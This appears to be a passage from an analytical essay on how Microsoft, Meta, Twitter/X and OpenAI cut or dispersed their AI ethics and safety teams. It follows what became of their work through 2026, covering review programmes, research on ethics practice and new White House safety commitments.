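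The Bing Image Creator memo can even support her argument, because a specialist who worked with the tool's engineers every day might have got the name filter into the plan before anyone set a launch date. Chowdhury also saw possible benefits in bringing ethics work closer to product development, provided that companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it.

But the specialist would have answered to the people whose work she was checking. Her manager would have been under the pressure that Montgomery described, and she would have needed more courage than a separate team to write the same memo. Montgomery told the ethics and society team that much of it had to move because the company was in a hurry, which is when an independent check is most useful. He did not tell them that embedded staff would be better at catching problems.

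Embedding can also spread the work so thinly that nobody really does it. Twitch, Amazon's streaming platform, laid off its small responsible AI team in March 2023 and made every team that worked on AI products accountable for bias, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a repost of a Financial Times article. But a former member of the team told The Washington Post that Twitch had also moved other employees who handled the issue as part of their jobs to different topics. If that is accurate, Twitch gave its AI product teams responsibility for bias while taking people who knew about it off the work.

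Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, did not object to embedding itself. She had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found ethical principles embedded across the organisation. But she told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. A central team can train embedded staff, compare problems across products and take up a specialist's case when her manager won't listen. It is especially useful when a technology is new and a company has yet to set its standards. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this point about AI teams in general. Generative AI was new to both companies' customers in 2023.

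Microsoft was in a better position than Meta on this point because it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which reviewed sensitive uses, so a worried designer could turn to somebody outside her own team. Meta promised that its former Responsible AI staff would support work across the company, but its statement did not name anyone they could take a dispute to.

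## What became of the work from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlasted the ethics and society team and took on more cases. Employees must report a planned use of AI to the office's Sensitive Uses programme if that use could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or threaten human rights. The programme received 300 cases in 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). In the year to June 2026, it handled more than 450 cases, and Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, according to the 2026 edition of the report.

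### Microsoft's staff and reviews

When Crampton defended the closure of the ethics and society team in May 2023, she said Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of that year it had more than 400, over half of them full time. The full-time group had grown by at least half, much faster than the total. The Star reported that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so part of the growth came from changing people's duties.

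Some of the new full-time posts were central jobs in testing products by attacking them, judging whether they were ready to launch, and building shared tools for this work. In October 2022 Montgomery had told the ethics and society team that its "central hub" would hand over to the product teams, yet within about a year Microsoft was adding central staff of another kind. It seems to have decided that embedded staff needed a centre after all, as Bryson had argued, though it staffed that centre with testers and reviewers.

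Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported the growth alongside the loss of the dissolved team. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was openly sceptical in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It guessed that the 400 people amounted to 300 full-time posts and compared them with an outside count of 7,133 AI employees, which put responsible AI at 4% of the AI workforce at most. Nobody has established what the right percentage would be.

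Microsoft gave no headcount in the main text of its 2026 report, so outsiders cannot tell whether staffing kept up with the work. The company handles nearly 2,500 reviews a year, or about ten every working day. To manage that number, it has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns requirements based on the product's risk. Microsoft says it added quality checks to catch products put in the wrong category.

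The reviewers have some authority. The Sensitive Uses team sets "mitigation requirements" for a project, which the ethics and society team could not do with its memo on Bing Image Creator. Microsoft also bans some uses outright. When the European Union's AI Act prohibited practices such as social scoring, the company sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find products that might be affected and added internal bans, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

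Microsoft did not report how many of the 2,500 reviews had stopped, delayed or changed a launch. Reviewers may have sent back hundreds of products for serious repairs, or hardly any. Microsoft offered case studies instead, and companies naturally pick those that went well.

One case study concerns MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft released in autumn 2025. Testers found that it might draw children when nobody had asked for them, such as when the request was for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. A team interested only in the launch date might have left the filter unchanged.

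The successor, MAI-Image-2, runs in Bing Image Creator, the tool that the ethics and society team's memo was about. Microsoft lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks its developers considered. The case study does not mention artists' styles, though Microsoft may block living artists' names without saying so. The company has addressed related problems. In 2023 it promised to pay the legal costs and damages of business customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, provided they used its safeguards, and it gave web publishers more control over how it used their content. These measures protect Microsoft's customers from artists' claims and help people who publish their own websites, but they do little for the illustrators the team had worried about.

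The 2024 report contains better evidence of a result. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had tested Microsoft's image tool Designer with prompts meant to produce misleading pictures, and 12% of the 275 images were problematic. After Microsoft improved its filters and ran the same prompts again, the share fell to 3.6%. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Microsoft knew the prompts when it made the changes.

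### The council that oversees the programme

A Responsible AI Council of senior executives oversees all this work and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead it. When Montgomery broke up most of the ethics and society team, he cited a demand for speed from Scott and one other executive.

The council may still have real influence, because a specialist who wants to delay a product needs the support of someone with power over the schedule, and Scott has considerable power. Twitter's ethics team got its bias bounty approved only because it had won the support of people at that level. But Scott is also responsible for getting AI to customers, which gives him a conflict of interest when the council considers delaying a launch. Microsoft's 2026 report describes the council's membership and meetings but gives no example of a launch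 that the council delayed. Staff can also raise concerns elsewhere, since the programme's leaders report to a committee of the board and Microsoft recently revised its whistleblower policy to cover AI.

### Meta's automated reviews and chatbot rules

Meta went further than Microsoft in automating reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for changes to its apps. Until then, human reviewers normally had to approve a change before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated ones. But NPR reported that the company was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

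Zvika Krieger, who had led the Responsible Innovation team that Meta disbanded in 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the company did not mainly judge them on privacy. He said self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking. His objection applies to embedding generally. Meta had moved responsibility towards the product teams, and it was now removing some of the people outside those teams who checked their work. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them, Business Insider reported.

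A more serious failure had come to light that August, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document Reuters had obtained was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were wrong and contradicted the company's policies.

There is no sign that the Responsible AI team would have reviewed these rules, or could have changed them, had it not been dispersed. The team had worked on recommendation systems and advertising, and by 2023 mostly on legal compliance. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist.

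The episode counts against Meta's argument for dispersing the team. The company had moved most of its members to the generative AI group to bring them closer to the products. Chatbots were among that group's main products, yet the rules still allowed something that almost any outsider would have rejected at once. It is not known whether any former member of the team saw the rules.

Meta has made firmer promises about catastrophic risks. Under its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk of enabling a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. This is strong review authority on paper, but it covers none of the harms the Responsible AI team worked on.

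### X's published code and Grok's images

Twitter published much of its ranking code at the end of March 2023, and Musk renamed the company X that July. Outsiders could read how the system combined its signals, but they did not get the trained models or the data behind them, so they could not repeat the ethics team's study of political amplification, which had needed a control group of real users. In 2023 the company also ended the free data access that many researchers had relied on. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that EU law requires. X published a newer version of its ranking code in January 2026.

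So Musk kept his promise about the code, and outsiders still found it harder to study the platform than they had in 2021.

In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into X. Users had been getting it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

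Twitter's ethics team never worked on an image generator, because Twitter did not have one. If the team had survived, it could have tested Grok's editing feature and would probably have found the problem quickly, since ordinary users did. But the team had no power to stop a launch in 2021, and it is hard to believe that Musk would have given it any, so its survival would have guaranteed a warning at most.

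### What studies of the work have found

Studying one company at a time makes it hard to separate the effect of losing a team from the effects of other changes. Interview studies cover more companies, but in less detail. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. They asked separately whether the interviewees had established regular practices and whether those practices had changed any products.

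The interviewees often managed to add ethics steps to release procedures, standardise documentation and build tools that other teams could reuse. They were much less successful at changing results, because they had no authority over products, depended on senior support and found it difficult to make a case about harms that had not happened yet. Ali and colleagues had found the same gap between practice and results a year earlier, and more mature procedures had not closed it.

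Product teams listened to two arguments, that a regulator might object and that the product would work badly. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", or work that covers only what fits compliance or product quality. The term describes fairly well how Meta's team narrowed towards legal compliance. It may also explain why Microsoft has a well-developed process for violent images and less to say about artists' incomes, although that is a guess from one case study.

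Their paper also raises a problem for Crampton's defence of embedding, which she based on how Microsoft had learned to manage privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that privacy staff at technology companies produce a lot of documentation while their employers keep them out of product decisions. If he is right, a company that models its responsible AI work on its privacy programme could reproduce this weakness.

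The review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies of people in industry, published from 2019 to August 2025. Its findings suggest that the profession survived the cuts of 2022 and 2023. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies had adopted toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lacked training and consistent support from their organisations, and the tools often did not suit the specific products they were working on.

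Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them an unusually close view of the subject but also an employer with an interest in the answer. Their findings about poor support are nonetheless unfavorable to the industry. The available evidence is a bigger limitation. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, while only nine studies included any from Asia. The literature is therefore useful for learning what practitioners find difficult, but it provides little evidence on whether a central team prevents more harm than the same number of embedded specialists.

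Deng and colleagues recommend regulation that demands real accountability instead of paperwork, and they note that companies start adding staff and skills when they expect a law. Microsoft's response to the AI Act fits this pattern. It began screening its existing products before the first bans took effect in February 2025, and by 2026 it had analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal standard. A law gives worried employees an argument that their managers cannot easily dismiss, at least about the harms it covers.

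### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The three dissolved teams worked on present-day products and depended on the goodwill of people with other priorities. A team working on the dangers of much more advanced AI might be safer from cuts if its company regarded those dangers as central to its mission. OpenAI provided a test of this idea in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Two senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

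The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research, and Microsoft and Meta had said much the same about their products. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never provided the share of computing power it promised.

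The case strongly resembles the earlier ones, but its timing has another explanation. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and a team that loses both its leaders in a week may well break up for that reason alone. The dispute over computing power is more informative because it began earlier. Computing power was the team's main resource, and OpenAI still controlled how much the team received, so a public promise, a famous leader and a subject the company called vital did not secure it. Some of the team's output survived, including its published work on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one.

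### The commitments of December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises to the White House, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, the first of which gives the companies until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

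The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the owner of X has now agreed to set up a safety team, four years after Musk dismissed nearly all of Twitter's ethics team. Meta has agreed to do the same three years after dispersing its own team. Microsoft is not among the six.

These teams will differ from the ones that were cut. The White House described only one control in any detail, and it is meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The announced goals do not include bias, privacy or the treatment of artists, so a company could meet every deadline without replacing the work of Twitter's or Meta's team.

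The external auditor is the accord's most promising part, since none of the three dissolved teams had an outsider responsible for noticing if the company began ignoring the team. But each company will hire its own auditor, and the White House did not say whether the auditor or the internal team could delay a launch. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding. It would not prevent Meta from forming a team by 31 December and dissolving it in the spring.
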